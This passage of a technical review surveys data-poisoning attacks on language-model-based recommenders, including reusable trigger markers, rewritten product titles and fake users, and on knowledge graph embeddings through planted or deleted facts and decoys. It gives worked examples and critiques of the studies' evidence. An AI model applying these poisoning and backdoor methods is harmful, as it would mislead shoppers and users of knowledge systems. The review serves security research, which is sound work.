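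When 1 percent of its training examples were poisoned, LLaRA chose the marked item in 96 to 100 percent of tests on music, film and video game data. A clean model chose it in at most 7 percent. The poisoning didn't reduce accuracy on normal prompts. TALLRec was also easy to poison, but it trained on only 16 examples, so the single poisoned one made up 6 percent of the data.

In each test of LLaRA, Ning and colleagues added the marker to one item in a list of candidates already in the prompt. A shop with a large catalogue needs an earlier step to pick the candidates, and the marker doesn't help an item get through that step unless the step also learned from the poisoned titles. A success rate near 100 percent therefore doesn't mean that nearly every user of a shop would see the item.

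This attack differs from the others in this report because its marker is reusable. An ordinary attacker chooses the target before the model trains, whereas anyone who knows the marker can add it to any title later. Ning and colleagues imagine an employee who plants the marker and sells it to merchants. An insider with access to the training data is the most plausible attacker, since an outsider would have to list products with odd titles and run the fake accounts that buy them.

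### Rewriting the description

An attacker can also promote an item with a title that looks genuine. In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied recommenders that turn each item's text into a vector with a language model and then score items in the usual way. One of them, MoRec, is SASRec with text vectors in place of learned item vectors. Their attack, TextSimu, uses no fake users. It finds the 50 popular items most similar to the target, extracts their most important keywords and has several language-model agents rewrite the target's text to match. The agents then revise the text according to how often the recommender shows the item.

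On Amazon beauty products, the rewritten target reached the top 50 for 2.8 percent of users with MoRec, the lowest rate, and 7.4 percent with Recformer, the highest. Recformer processes the whole history as text. Attacks that changed only a few letters or words got the target into the top 50 for at most 0.14 percent of users. On a much larger set of office products, TextSimu's rate was 0.9 to 1.3 percent. Adding fake users who chose random items raised the rate for Recformer on the beauty data from 7.4 to 9.9 percent.

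Wang, Gao and colleagues explicitly allow the attacker to write untrue descriptions, and they set no limit on how much the new text may differ from the original. Some of the attack's gain may therefore come from describing a different product, which a shop could punish as false advertising regardless of its effect on the recommender.

In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) attacked a film recommender that first retrieves films with suitable descriptions and then has a language model rank them. The attacker changes no more than about 10 percent of a film's description, adding emotional words, borrowing phrases from popular films, or both.

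Nazary and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that small edits reliably move items up or down. Doing both improved the average rank of unpopular films from 7.00 to 4.67 in one version of the system and worsened it from 5.27 to 7.50 in another. When they tried to demote popular films, those films' average rank improved instead in 16 of 18 comparisons. The averages may cover only the films that made the list, which would explain why unpopular films start at rank 7. If so, an edit that brought a film onto the list in 18th place would count as a failure.

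Attackers can also use language models to write reviews to make fake users' ratings more convincing, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*.

### Attacking a model with a hidden prompt

A platform normally keeps its prompt secret, which makes it harder to train a good surrogate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, designed an attack called PUDA for this case. The attacker sees 20 percent of the interactions and can make a limited number of queries. PUDA has three steps:

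1. A language model looks at real histories and the items that came next, and guesses instructions that could have produced them. PUDA tests each guess on the surrogate, combines and alters the best ones, and stops when the score no longer improves. It trains the surrogate with the winning prompt, on the visible histories and on altered copies that the victim has labelled.
2. A language model rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and of items that the surrogate recommends often. The new title is supposed to stay close to the old one in meaning and wording.
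3. The surrogate helps to write fake histories. Each starts with a popular item. The next item comes from a pool that contains the surrogate's recommendations, the targets and other popular items, and PUDA picks the one that makes the history most similar to the average real history.

The published rule for the third step doesn't favour the target over the rest of the pool, so it's unclear what ensures that the fake users choose it. PUDA also doesn't seem to enforce its limits on rewriting strictly. It changed "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". By the paper's measure, the two titles share 5 of 11 distinct words, or 0.45, which is below the 0.7 threshold for beauty products. PUDA keeps its best attempt when it runs out of tries, which may have happened here.

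Zhao, Wang and colleagues attacked SPRec, a recommender based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They promoted five of the least popular items in each dataset, using fake users equal in number to 2 percent of the real ones. On the beauty data, the targets' HR@10 nearly quadrupled, from 0.0105 percent to 0.0405 percent. With 40,226 users, that is an increase from about 4 people to about 16, and it took about 800 fake accounts.

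A recommender that picked ten of the 54,542 beauty products at random would show any given product to 0.018 percent of users. In the top 50, random picking would give 0.092 percent, and PUDA's rate was 0.093 percent. The attack got products that the model had almost never recommended to appear about as often as they would by chance.

On Goodreads, a dataset of books, HR@10 was zero both before and after the attack. HR@50 rose from zero to 0.066 percent, or about 4 of 6,031 users, so the relative increase is infinite. An attack that only inserted punctuation into the titles achieved the same HR@50. On Steam, a dataset of video games, HR@10 rose from zero to 0.0105 percent, or about 3 users.

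PUDA matched or beat the other text attacks on hit ratio in every test, so its design probably has some merit. But each difference amounts to only a few users, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues report only averages over three runs. On the beauty data, the reported NDCG@10 is slightly higher than the hit ratio, which is impossible under the usual definitions, so differences in the last digits are weak evidence.

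### Are the new designs more exposed?

Models that read text are exposed to more kinds of attack. A seller can edit a title for free, without creating fake accounts or breaking into anything. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls recommenders that rely on text especially vulnerable to text attacks. The best evidence comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues, who found on all three of their datasets that TextSimu worked better the more a model relied on text. The four models they tested also differ in other ways, but a recommender that never reads descriptions can't be vulnerable to this attack.

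Recommenders built on language models are not necessarily easier to poison with fake users. DDSP, with half PUDA's share of fake users, got its target into the top ten for 4.3 percent of users of a SASRec model trained on beauty products. PUDA managed 0.04 percent against a language model. The comparison is rough, because PUDA was tested on a catalogue more than four times as large and promoted five items instead of one, but a hundredfold difference still suggests that language models are not the weaker design. Knowing what product titles mean may even protect them, because it gives them a basis for recommending or ignoring a product that doesn't depend on users' histories.

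Zhang, Duan and colleagues attribute their results to the way generative recommenders write item codes, but they didn't run the attack on an older recommender, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the codes are responsible. Fake users who all choose the target straight after the trigger should also steer FPMC, the order-aware model that LOKI attacked, and SASRec might learn the association too. The study's most surprising result, a 43.3-point lift from random items and a trigger, could therefore occur in next-item recommenders in general. Training SASRec and FPMC on the same fake histories and testing them on the same cut-off histories would show how much of the effect comes from the codes.

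## Moving an entity's embedding by adding or deleting facts

Fake users promote an item by pulling its vector towards real users. An attacker can similarly move the vector of an entity in a knowledge graph, such as Albert Einstein, by adding or deleting facts that mention it. In the first study of poisoning against knowledge graph embedding models, Zhang and colleagues work out which way the entity's vector should move, then look for the few additions or deletions that would push it that way. The search requires no retraining, and choosing the changes for one target fact took between 0.13 and 14 seconds on a laptop with 4 GB of memory.

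### Choosing an entity and a direction

To make (Einstein, profession, scientist) look less plausible, an attacker could try to move the vector of Einstein, of "scientist" or of the relation "profession". Zhang and colleagues leave relations alone because each one appears in so many facts that a few changes hardly affect it. They say Freebase has 30 million entities and 1,345 relation types, but the second figure is the count for FB15k. Even within FB15k, an average relation appears in about 360 training facts, compared with about 65 for an average entity.

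Suppose the attacker decides to move Einstein. The gradient of the target fact's plausibility with respect to Einstein's vector is the direction in which plausibility rises fastest, so the attacker wants the opposite:

desired shift = −(step size) × gradient.

For TransE, let plausibility be the negative squared distance between h + r and t. In the earlier example, Einstein was at (0.6, 0.8), "profession" at (0.1, −0.2) and "scientist" at (0.8, 0.6). The fact would fit perfectly if Einstein were at t − r = (0.7, 0.8), the fact's ideal position for Einstein. This is to the right of Einstein's current position, so the attacker wants to move Einstein left. With a shift of 0.5, the goal is (0.1, 0.8).

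### Scoring each possible change

Every training fact about Einstein has its own ideal position and pulls his vector towards it. A fact is worth deleting if it is plausible now but would be implausible after the shift, because such a fact resists the move. Zhang and colleagues therefore use

deletion score = f(now) − λ₁ × f(after the shift),

where f is the fact's plausibility and λ₁ is a weight. Suppose that the graph contains three facts about Einstein and λ₁ is 1.

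| Fact about Einstein | Ideal position | Plausibility now | Plausibility after the shift | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field, physics | (1.0, 0.9) | −0.17 | −0.82 | 0.65 |
| Award, Nobel Prize | (0.5, 0.7) | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Instrument, violin | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

The attacker would delete the fact about physics and keep the one about the violin, which already pulls Einstein to the left.

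For additions, the two terms change places:

addition score = λ₂ × f(after the shift) − λ₃ × f(now).

Suppose a false fact linking Einstein to opera has its ideal position at (−0.4, 0.8). The fact's plausibility is −1 now and would be −0.25 after the shift, so it scores 0.75 if both weights are 1. With equal weights, the score keeps rising as the ideal position moves further left, even past the attacker's goal. A larger λ₂ prevents this by favouring facts that fit the goal.

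The attacker scores all the candidates, or a sample if there are too many, and makes the M highest-scoring changes, where M is the budget for each target fact.

The addition score favors facts that the clean model rates as implausible, so the graph's maintainers could catch them by running their existing model on each new fact and inspecting the ones with low scores. *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (Banerjee, Chu and colleagues, 2021) introduces RATA, an attack designed to evade this check by limiting the total implausibility of the planted facts. Against TransE, RATA was roughly as effective as Zhang and colleagues' additions, with 80 percent of their total implausibility.

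### Why sparsely described entities are fragile

A simplified version of TransE shows how far one changed fact can move an entity. Suppose that training minimises the squared distances for the n true facts about Einstein, keeps all other vectors fixed and ignores false triples. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, so

(h + r₁ − t₁) + … + (h + r_n − t_n) = 0,

h = (1/n) × ((t₁ − r₁) + … + (t_n − r_n)).

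Einstein's vector is the average of the ideal positions, which for the three facts above is (0.6, 0.8). If the attacker plants a fact with ideal position p, the average becomes

new h = (nh + p)/(n + 1) = h + (p − h)/(n + 1).

One planted fact therefore moves h 1/(n + 1) of the way to p. The opera fact is 1 unit to the left of Einstein. With three real facts, planting it moves Einstein a quarter of a unit, to (0.35, 0.8). With 30 real facts and the same starting point, it moves Einstein only 1/31 of a unit, to about (0.57, 0.8).

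In the earlier example, "painter" was at (0, 1), so it would fit Einstein best if he were at (−0.1, 1.2). To make "painter" a more plausible profession than "scientist", the attacker has to move Einstein more than 0.4 to the left. This takes three planted facts like the one about opera if Einstein has three real facts, and 21 if he has 30.

Deleting a fact moves the vector away from that fact's ideal position by 1/(n − 1) of the distance between them. Without the physics fact, Einstein moves to (0.4, 0.75), and the squared distance for the target fact rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. These numbers are only a rough guide because in real training the neighbouring vectors also move and false triples also affect the vector's position.

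*Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) describes the number of facts per entity as extremely skewed in all the usual datasets, with some entities having hundreds or thousands. An entity with 300 facts is about 100 times as likely to appear in a randomly drawn fact as an entity with three. Experiments that target randomly drawn facts therefore mostly test attacks on entities with many facts, and probably understate the risk to those with few.

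### Working through the neighbours

A maintainer who checks every fact about Einstein will see the changes described so far. An indirect attack avoids this by changing facts about a neighbour of Einstein, such as physics. If the vector for physics moves, the ideal position of (Einstein, field, physics) moves with it and pulls Einstein's vector along.

The attacker first works out where the neighbour should go. Zhang and colleagues look for the fixed-length shift that most increases the plausibility of the connecting fact with Einstein at the goal position, relative to its plausibility with Einstein at the current position. For TransE with squared distance, the neighbour should move in the same direction as Einstein. The attacker can repeat this step for neighbours of neighbours, then score additions and deletions at the far end of the path as in a direct attack.

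A fact planted about a neighbour moves the target entity much less than one planted about the target itself. In the simplified model, if physics moves, Einstein moves 1/n as far, because only one of his n facts has changed. In the WordNet data, where an average entity has about seven facts, a fact planted directly closes 1/8 of the gap. A fact planted about a neighbour moves the neighbour 1/8 of the gap and the target 1/56. With FB15k's average of 65 facts per entity, the target moves 1/66 of the gap directly and 1/4,290 through a neighbour.

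Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the score of each indirect change. The penalty grows with the average number of facts per entity on the path and with the largest number for any one entity, since a single very well-connected entity can block the effect. But their experiments used only neighbours one step away. On these paths, only the target entity dilutes the effect, and it is the same for every neighbour, so the experiments don't test whether the penalty helps to choose a path.

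The advantage of this attack is that checking for it takes a lot of work. If every entity has 65 neighbours, more than 4,000 entities can be two steps away, and the number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add that even a maintainer who found the suspicious facts could not tell which fact the attacker was targeting.

### Tests on 100 target facts

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 target facts at random from the FB15k test set and 100 from the WN18 test set. They made all the changes at once and trained TransE, TransR and RESCAL on the altered data. TransR maps entities into a separate space for each relation, and RESCAL represents each relation as a matrix. For comparison, they made the same numbers of random changes.

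The table shows the MRR for the target facts. For each target, the attacker could delete one fact or add six on WN18, and delete four or add eight on FB15k.

| Data and model | Clean | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
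| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Deleting facts from WN18 did by far the most damage. With RESCAL, deleting one chosen fact per target cut Hits@10 from 0.72 to 0.05, while deleting a random one cut it only to 0.67. Adding facts to FB15k had little effect. With TransE, eight chosen additions lowered MRR no more than eight random ones did, although they lowered Hits@10 slightly further, to 0.42 instead of 0.46.

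Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of facts per entity, and the simplified model is consistent with that. But the model doesn't explain why one deletion on WN18 did more damage than six additions. For an entity with seven facts, one deletion moves the vector away from the deleted fact by 1/6 of the gap between them, while six additions at the same point move it towards that point by 6/13 of the gap. The attacker can also plant facts much further away than any real one, which makes the gap larger for additions.

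Mirror facts, which reverse the target fact, are a likely explanation. The training set often contains them because WordNet records many relationships in both directions. In one example from *LLMAtKGE* (2025), which uses a language model to choose the changes, the target is (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), and the language model identifies (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish) as the fact whose removal would make the KGE model less confident. In TransE, a mirror fact has nearly the same ideal position as the target fact, so deleting it removes the most direct evidence for the target. The published deletion rule considers only facts that have the chosen entity as their head, so it would find the mirror fact only when the attacker moves the target fact's tail. Counting how often the attack deleted mirror facts would show how much of the damage they explain.

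Zhang and colleagues consider these budgets small enough for the attack to go unnoticed. That is reasonable for the graph as a whole but less so for a single entity, since six additions would nearly double the number of facts about a typical WN18 entity. In tests with TransE on WN18, each further change did less damage, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the best candidates running out. Averaging would have the same effect even if good candidates never ran out. Six planted facts move an entity with seven real ones 46 percent of the way to the position that best fits the planted facts, and 12 move it only 63 percent.

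Banerjee and colleagues repeated the direct adding attack on both datasets, with 100 targets chosen at random from the 500 test facts that the model scored as most plausible. TransE's MRR fell from 0.33 to 0.27 on FB15k and from 0.41 to 0.29 on WN18. For targets from the 500 least plausible test facts, it fell from 0.27 to 0.23 on FB15k and from 0.35 to 0.26 on WN18. Banerjee and colleagues did not test deletions, because earlier work on ordinary graphs had found that defenders can easily detect missing training data. If this also applies to knowledge graphs, deletion, the most damaging change in the first study, is the most likely to expose the attacker.

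The indirect attacks could change more facts per target than the direct ones, but had smaller effects. The attacker could add 20 facts or delete 5 per target on WN18, and add 60 or delete 20 on FB15k. MRR fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in ten of the twelve tests. The largest drop was from 0.44 to 0.34, for TransR after additions on WN18. Random changes moved MRR by up to 0.05, so any one of the small drops could be chance. But the attack did better than random changes in all twelve tests, so it probably has a real effect. The attack also required many additions on FB15k, where 60 for each of 100 targets make 6,000 planted facts, more than 1 percent of the training set.

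### Making a false fact look true

Zhang and colleagues present their method as a way to degrade or promote a fact. In principle, an attacker who wants to promote a fact only has to follow the gradient instead of opposing it. But all their experiments, and all those of Banerjee and colleagues, degrade facts. Both groups say this focus involves no loss of generality.

Making a false fact rank first is probably harder than making a true fact rank lower, even though the formulas for the two attacks are alike. To lower a true fact, the attacker can move the entity almost anywhere else. To make a false fact rank first, the attacker has to move the entity closer to the ideal position for that fact than to the ideal positions for thousands of competing entities. Most later studies also try to degrade predictions, as *RAG Safety* (2025) notes. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference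 Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) does promote false facts, but only as decoys to push a true one down.

The simplest way to promote a false fact would be to add it to the graph, but anyone who checked that fact would find it. In *MaSS* (2023), the attacker instead plants an "indicative path", a chain of facts from which the model infers the false one. Suppose the attacker wants a model to predict (Einstein, nationality, Australia). The graph already contains (Perth, located in, Australia), so the attacker adds (Einstein, born in, Perth). People usually have the nationality of the country they were born in, so TransE may learn vectors for which "born in" + "located in" is close to "nationality". The planted fact's ideal position for Einstein is then

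Perth − born in ≈ Australia − located in − born in ≈ Australia − nationality.

The false fact about Einstein's nationality has the same ideal position, so in the simplified model, planting the birthplace moves his embedding about as far as planting the false nationality would.

*Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) describes how the attack finds its paths. An existing algorithm proposes sequences of relations that could stand in for the target relation. A gradient-based search then fills in entities of the right type, so that a birthplace has to be a place. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' additions, the planted facts should be plausible, because the theory in *MaSS* links the attack's success to the plausibility of the facts on the path. The attack doesn't require access to the victim model, and *MaSS* reports that it worked against six KGE models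 without impairing their normal use.

In *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024), the attacker made TransE predict chosen false facts from WN18RR, a revised version of WN18, with 100 percent success. That attacker takes part in federated training and can send the victim poisoned model updates, which someone who edits a public graph can't do. The ROAR attack, from *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), aims to make a question-answering system give a chosen answer. It computes the embeddings that would lead to that answer, then plants the plausible facts that come closest to producing them.

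Research on explaining predictions comes closest to testing Zhang and colleagues' method for promotion. Rossi and colleagues' tool, Kelpie, looks for facts that would make a model give other entities the same answer. For example, adding (Xi Jinping, president of, USA) might make the model predict that Xi's nationality is American. Kelpie estimates the effect by training a new copy of the entity with the extra facts while all other vectors stay fixed, as in the simplified model above. It compares this copy with one trained on the original facts, because retraining alone can change the ranks a little.

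Rossi and colleagues also adapted the method of Zhang and colleagues to this task. According to *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025), the adapted version picks the single fact that most improves the score of the desired answer. Kelpie, which can combine up to four facts, beat the existing methods in almost all of Rossi and colleagues' tests. Kelpie accepts a set of facts that achieves 90 percent of the possible improvement in rank, averaged over the entities it is trying to change. For example, raising "USA" from 101st place to 11th would be enough, even though it would still be outside the top ten.

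## Finding the training facts that support one prediction

The direct attack of Zhang and colleagues starts with an entity and a direction in which to move its vector. Later researchers have mostly started with the prediction. They look for the training fact that most increases the target fact's plausibility, then delete it or add a fact that counteracts it. Their methods differ in how they find that training fact and how much the attacker must know about the model.

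The examples below all use one small graph. The model predicts that (Elsa, spouse, Einstein) is true. This target fact isn't in the training data, but these five facts are:

- (Einstein, spouse, Elsa)
- (Ilse, stepfather, Einstein)
- (Ilse, mother, Elsa)
- (Hans Albert, father, Einstein)
- (Einstein, field, physics)

The mirror fact, (Einstein, spouse, Elsa), is enough to infer the answer. The two facts about Ilse, Elsa's daughter from an earlier marriage, are almost enough together. The facts about Hans Albert and physics help little.

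### Estimating each fact's influence

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, which estimates how much the target's score would change if one fact were added or removed and the model retrained. Like the influence function in LOKI, CRIAGE divides the fact's gradient by the curvature of the loss on the rest of the data. To save time, it considers only facts with the same tail as the target and assumes that only the tail's vector changes.

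In DistMult, the target's score is z·t, where t is the tail's vector and z is the head's vector multiplied entry by entry by the relation's vector. Let z′ be the same product for another fact with that tail. If the data resist movement equally in every direction, removing that fact lowers the target's score by about

(1 − p)(z·z′) / (c + p(1 − p)|z′|²).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the removed fact, c is the curvature of the loss, and |z′| is the length of z′. A fact has more influence if z′ points in the same direction as z, and less if the model already fits the fact well.

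In the example, suppose Einstein is at (1, 0.5), the target's z is (0.7, 0.2), and c is 2. For the stepfather fact, z′ is (0.5, 0.4), which gives a score of 0.7 and a p of 0.67, so removing the fact would lower the target's score by about 0.07. For the father fact, z′ is (0.1, 0.6), and removing it would lower the target's score by only about 0.04. CRIAGE would therefore delete the stepfather fact. It would miss the mirror fact because that fact's tail is Elsa.

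In the full formula, c is a matrix. If each vector has 200 numbers, c has 40,000 entries, while the complete Hessian for a graph of 40,000 entities would have more than 60 trillion.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked CRIAGE's estimates on two tiny graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104). For each of ten random targets, they removed the neighbouring facts one at a time, retraining the model each time. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true effects was 0.94 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship. The full influence function reached 0.99 on both, but it ran out of memory when the vectors had more than ten numbers. Ranking the facts by the model's own plausibility scores gave correlations of −0.01 and 0.01, so a fact's plausibility did not predict its influence.

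Finding a fact to add is harder because there are so many candidates. YAGO3-10, a graph with about 123,000 entities, has about 4.5 million possible additions for a single target. CRIAGE first uses gradients to find the most damaging z′, which need not belong to any real fact. A small neural network then translates z′ into a head and a relation. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave the network vectors from real facts, it recovered the right pair in 89.5 to 98 percent of cases.

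Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted one fact for each of 5,000 test facts. For each target, the strongest version of the attack either lowered the true fact's score or raised the score of the false fact ranked just below it. This cut DistMult's MRR from 0.46 to 0.37 on YAGO3-10 and from 0.94 to 0.84 on WN18, while adding random facts left it at 0.44 and 0.93. In all four combinations of model and graph, raising the false fact's score was more effective at displacing the right answer from first place than lowering the true fact's score. They suggest that this is because no existing evidence supports the false fact, so its score is easier to change.

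The paper's introduction reports larger drops in Hits@1, of up to 27.3 and 50.7 points, but these come from 100 targets per graph for which the right answer was only just ahead of the next-best one. Across all test facts, the largest drop was 15.2 points. Many of the planted facts were also absurd, such as (United States, has won prize, India), so even a crude check of entity types would have caught them.

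### Measuring similarity instead

One can find influential facts with less computation by looking for those that resemble the target. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) compared several measures of resemblance with the influence function in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*. DistMult scores each fact by adding up a list of products, and one can compare this list with the target's by dot product, cosine similarity (which ignores vector length) or distance.

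In the example, the target's list is (0.7, 0.1).

| Training fact | List of products | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Einstein, spouse, Elsa) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (Ilse, stepfather, Einstein) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| (Ilse, mother, Elsa) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| (Hans Albert, father, Einstein) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| (Einstein, field, physics) | (1.2, 2.0) | 1.04 | 0.63 | 1.96 |

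With DistMult, the order of multiplication makes no difference, so the mirror fact always has the same list as the target. Cosine and distance therefore rank the mirror fact first whenever the graph contains one. The dot product ranks the physics fact first because the numbers in that fact's list are large.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested these measures on WN18RR and on FB15k-237, a revised version of FB15k. They chose up to 100 test facts that the model ranked first, deleted one neighbouring fact for each, and retrained the model. On WN18RR, deleting the neighbours chosen by cosine or distance cut DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.25. Choosing by dot product cut it only to 0.89, about the same as deleting a random neighbour (0.87). CRIAGE cut it to 0.73, even though it, like every other method in the test, could choose from facts about either of the target's entities.

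Deleting the facts chosen by the influence function brought MRR to 0.28, which is no better than cosine. Choosing the 100 deletions took 79 minutes, compared with 0.06 seconds for distance. Comparing the gradients of the training fact and the predicted fact, without accounting for how the other training data limits the effect of a deletion, also brought MRR to about 0.28.

That last result seems to conflict with the tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which leaving out the resistance cut the influence function's rank correlation on Nations from 0.99 to 0.12. But those tests ranked all of a target's neighbours, whereas an attacker needs only the top one. A single fact is also unlikely to stand out on Nations, which has more than 200 facts per entity. WN18RR often contains a mirror fact that almost any sensible measure will find.

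Similarity measures worked poorly against ConvE, which passes its vectors through a convolutional neural network. On WN18RR, deleting the facts chosen by cosine similarity left ConvE's MRR at 0.87, while deleting those chosen by the best gradient measure cut it to 0.17. Swapping head and tail changes ConvE's calculation, so the mirror fact no longer looks identical to the target.

To choose a fact to add, Bhardwaj and colleagues take the most influential fact and replace one of its entities with the least similar entity in the graph. In the example, this might produce (Einstein, spouse, Mount Everest). These additions had a small effect, lowering DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.89, compared with 0.99 for random additions.

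### Raising a decoy through relation patterns

Such additions achieve so little against DistMult because the model gives (Elsa, spouse, Einstein) and its mirror fact, (Einstein, spouse, Elsa), the same score. The target will therefore score well as long as the mirror fact stays in the training data. An attacker who can only add facts does better by raising a false answer's score above the true answer's.

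In their study of relation patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues call the false answer a decoy. Suppose the decoy is (Elsa, spouse, Julius Caesar). The attacker can't plant it directly, because the standard evaluation removes known facts from the ranking. Instead, the attacker plants facts from which the model will infer it, using one of three patterns:

- Symmetry: if a relation works in both directions, the attacker plants (Julius Caesar, spouse, Elsa).
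- Inversion: if another relation is the reverse of "spouse", such as "husband of", the attacker plants (Julius Caesar, husband of, Elsa).
- Composition: if "child" followed by "father" usually leads to a spouse, the attacker plants (Elsa, child, Caesarion) and (Caesarion, father, Julius Caesar).

The last of these facts is what many historians believe, and a real graph might already contain it.

The attacker uses the model's vectors to find suitable relations. In TransE, the vectors of two inverse relations add up to about zero, and the vectors for "child" and "father" should add up to roughly the vector for "spouse". For DistMult, the attacker multiplies the vectors instead of adding them.

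Bhardwaj and colleagues choose the decoy entity in one of three ways. They take the entity ranked just below the true answer, the entity least similar to the true answer, or the one that most violates the pattern. To measure violation, let p be the model's probability for the planted fact and q its probability for the decoy. The pattern's truth value is

1 − p + pq,

and the attacker picks the entity with the lowest value. For symmetry in DistMult, p and q are equal, so the value is 1 − p + p², which is lowest at p = 0.5. The rule then picks the entity about which the model is least certain.

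The targets were test facts that the model ranked in the top ten, and the attacker chose one decoy for each of the two entities in a target. Exploiting symmetry worked best. On WN18RR, it cut DistMult's MRR from 0.90 to 0.57 and ConvE's from 0.92 to 0.61, while random additions near the target left them at 0.86 and 0.90. On FB15k-237, the best symmetry attack cut ConvE's MRR from 0.61 to 0.51, compared with 0.56 for random additions.

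These budgets are larger than those in the deletion tests. Two additions for each of DistMult's 1,315 targets on WN18RR come to about 2,600 planted facts, or 3 percent of the training set. The attack on DistMult also avoids the rule against planting decoys. DistMult gives a fact and its mirror the same score, so planting (Julius Caesar, spouse, Elsa) has the same effect as planting the decoy, (Elsa, spouse, Julius Caesar), but the evaluation doesn't remove the decoy from the ranking. Anyone who asked the model for Elsa's spouse and got Caesar would still be misled.

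Inversion had little effect on WN18RR and FB15k-237, whose makers had removed inverse relations. On WN18, which still has them, inversion cut the MRR of ComplEx from 0.99 to 0.84, and symmetry cut it to 0.89. ComplEx is a version of DistMult that distinguishes head from tail. Composition backfired against TransE on WN18RR, where it raised the targets' MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues think the planted chains helped TransE learn the pattern, which improved its predictions in general.

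### Learning the rules of the graph

An attacker can also look for regularities in the graph without using a model at all. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, do this with AnyBURL, a program that learns logical rules. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of its predictions that are correct. For the small graph, AnyBURL might learn two rules:

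- If Y is X's spouse, X is Y's spouse (confidence 0.95).
- If Z's mother is X and Z's stepfather is Y, Y is X's spouse (confidence 0.80).

Both rules predict the target. The attack chooses the rule with the higher confidence and deletes the fact that rule relies on, which here is the mirror fact. If the graph had no mirror fact, the attack would delete one of the two facts about Ilse at random.

To create a fact to add, Betz and colleagues replace an entity in the supporting fact with one that never appears in that position with that relation. This produces a senseless statement, such as (photosynthesis, spouse, Elsa).

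AnyBURL takes 100 seconds to learn rules for a graph, and each attack then takes about 0.05 seconds. Betz and colleagues compared it with the similarity and gradient measures of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which require access to the model. On WN18RR, AnyBURL's deletions cut DistMult's MRR to 0.244, and the best gradient measure cut it to 0.237. AnyBURL's additions were the most effective against ConvE, with an MRR of 0.878 compared with 0.927 for the next best method. AnyBURL came first or second in 17 of 24 combinations of model, graph, type of change and metric.

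### Using the words in the facts

Two more recent attacks use language models, which can draw on the names and descriptions of entities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe PLM-Attack in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. The attack uses a language model to turn facts into vectors and random walks to account for the graph's structure, then picks the facts likely to have the most impact.

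*LLMAtKGE* treats choosing a fact to delete as a multiple-choice question. One language model is first trained further on the graph, including on information about entities several steps away. It then turns the facts around the target into vectors and keeps those most similar to the target, usually between 3 and 30. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, selects a fact from this shortlist to delete and explains the choice.

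To add a fact, the attacker takes an influential fact and replaces one of its entities, choosing from well-connected entities two or three steps from the target. These should be close enough to seem relevant but far enough away to mislead.

In the small graph, a language model could choose the mirror fact from its general knowledge that marriage is symmetric. The worked example in the WN18RR prompt also strongly hints at choosing the mirror fact, because it recommends deleting (call, verb group, telephone) when the target is (telephone, verb group, call). Without the example, the attack still cut DistMult's MRR to 0.24, compared with 0.21 with it.

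### The methods side by side

*LLMAtKGE* also compares attacks from most of these families under the same conditions. The attacker changes one training fact per target, and every target ranks first before the attack, so MRR starts at 1.00. The table shows DistMult's MRR after each attack.

| Attack | WN18RR, deletion | WN18RR, addition | FB15k-237, deletion | FB15k-237, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
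| Random changes | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct attack | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| AnyBURL | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
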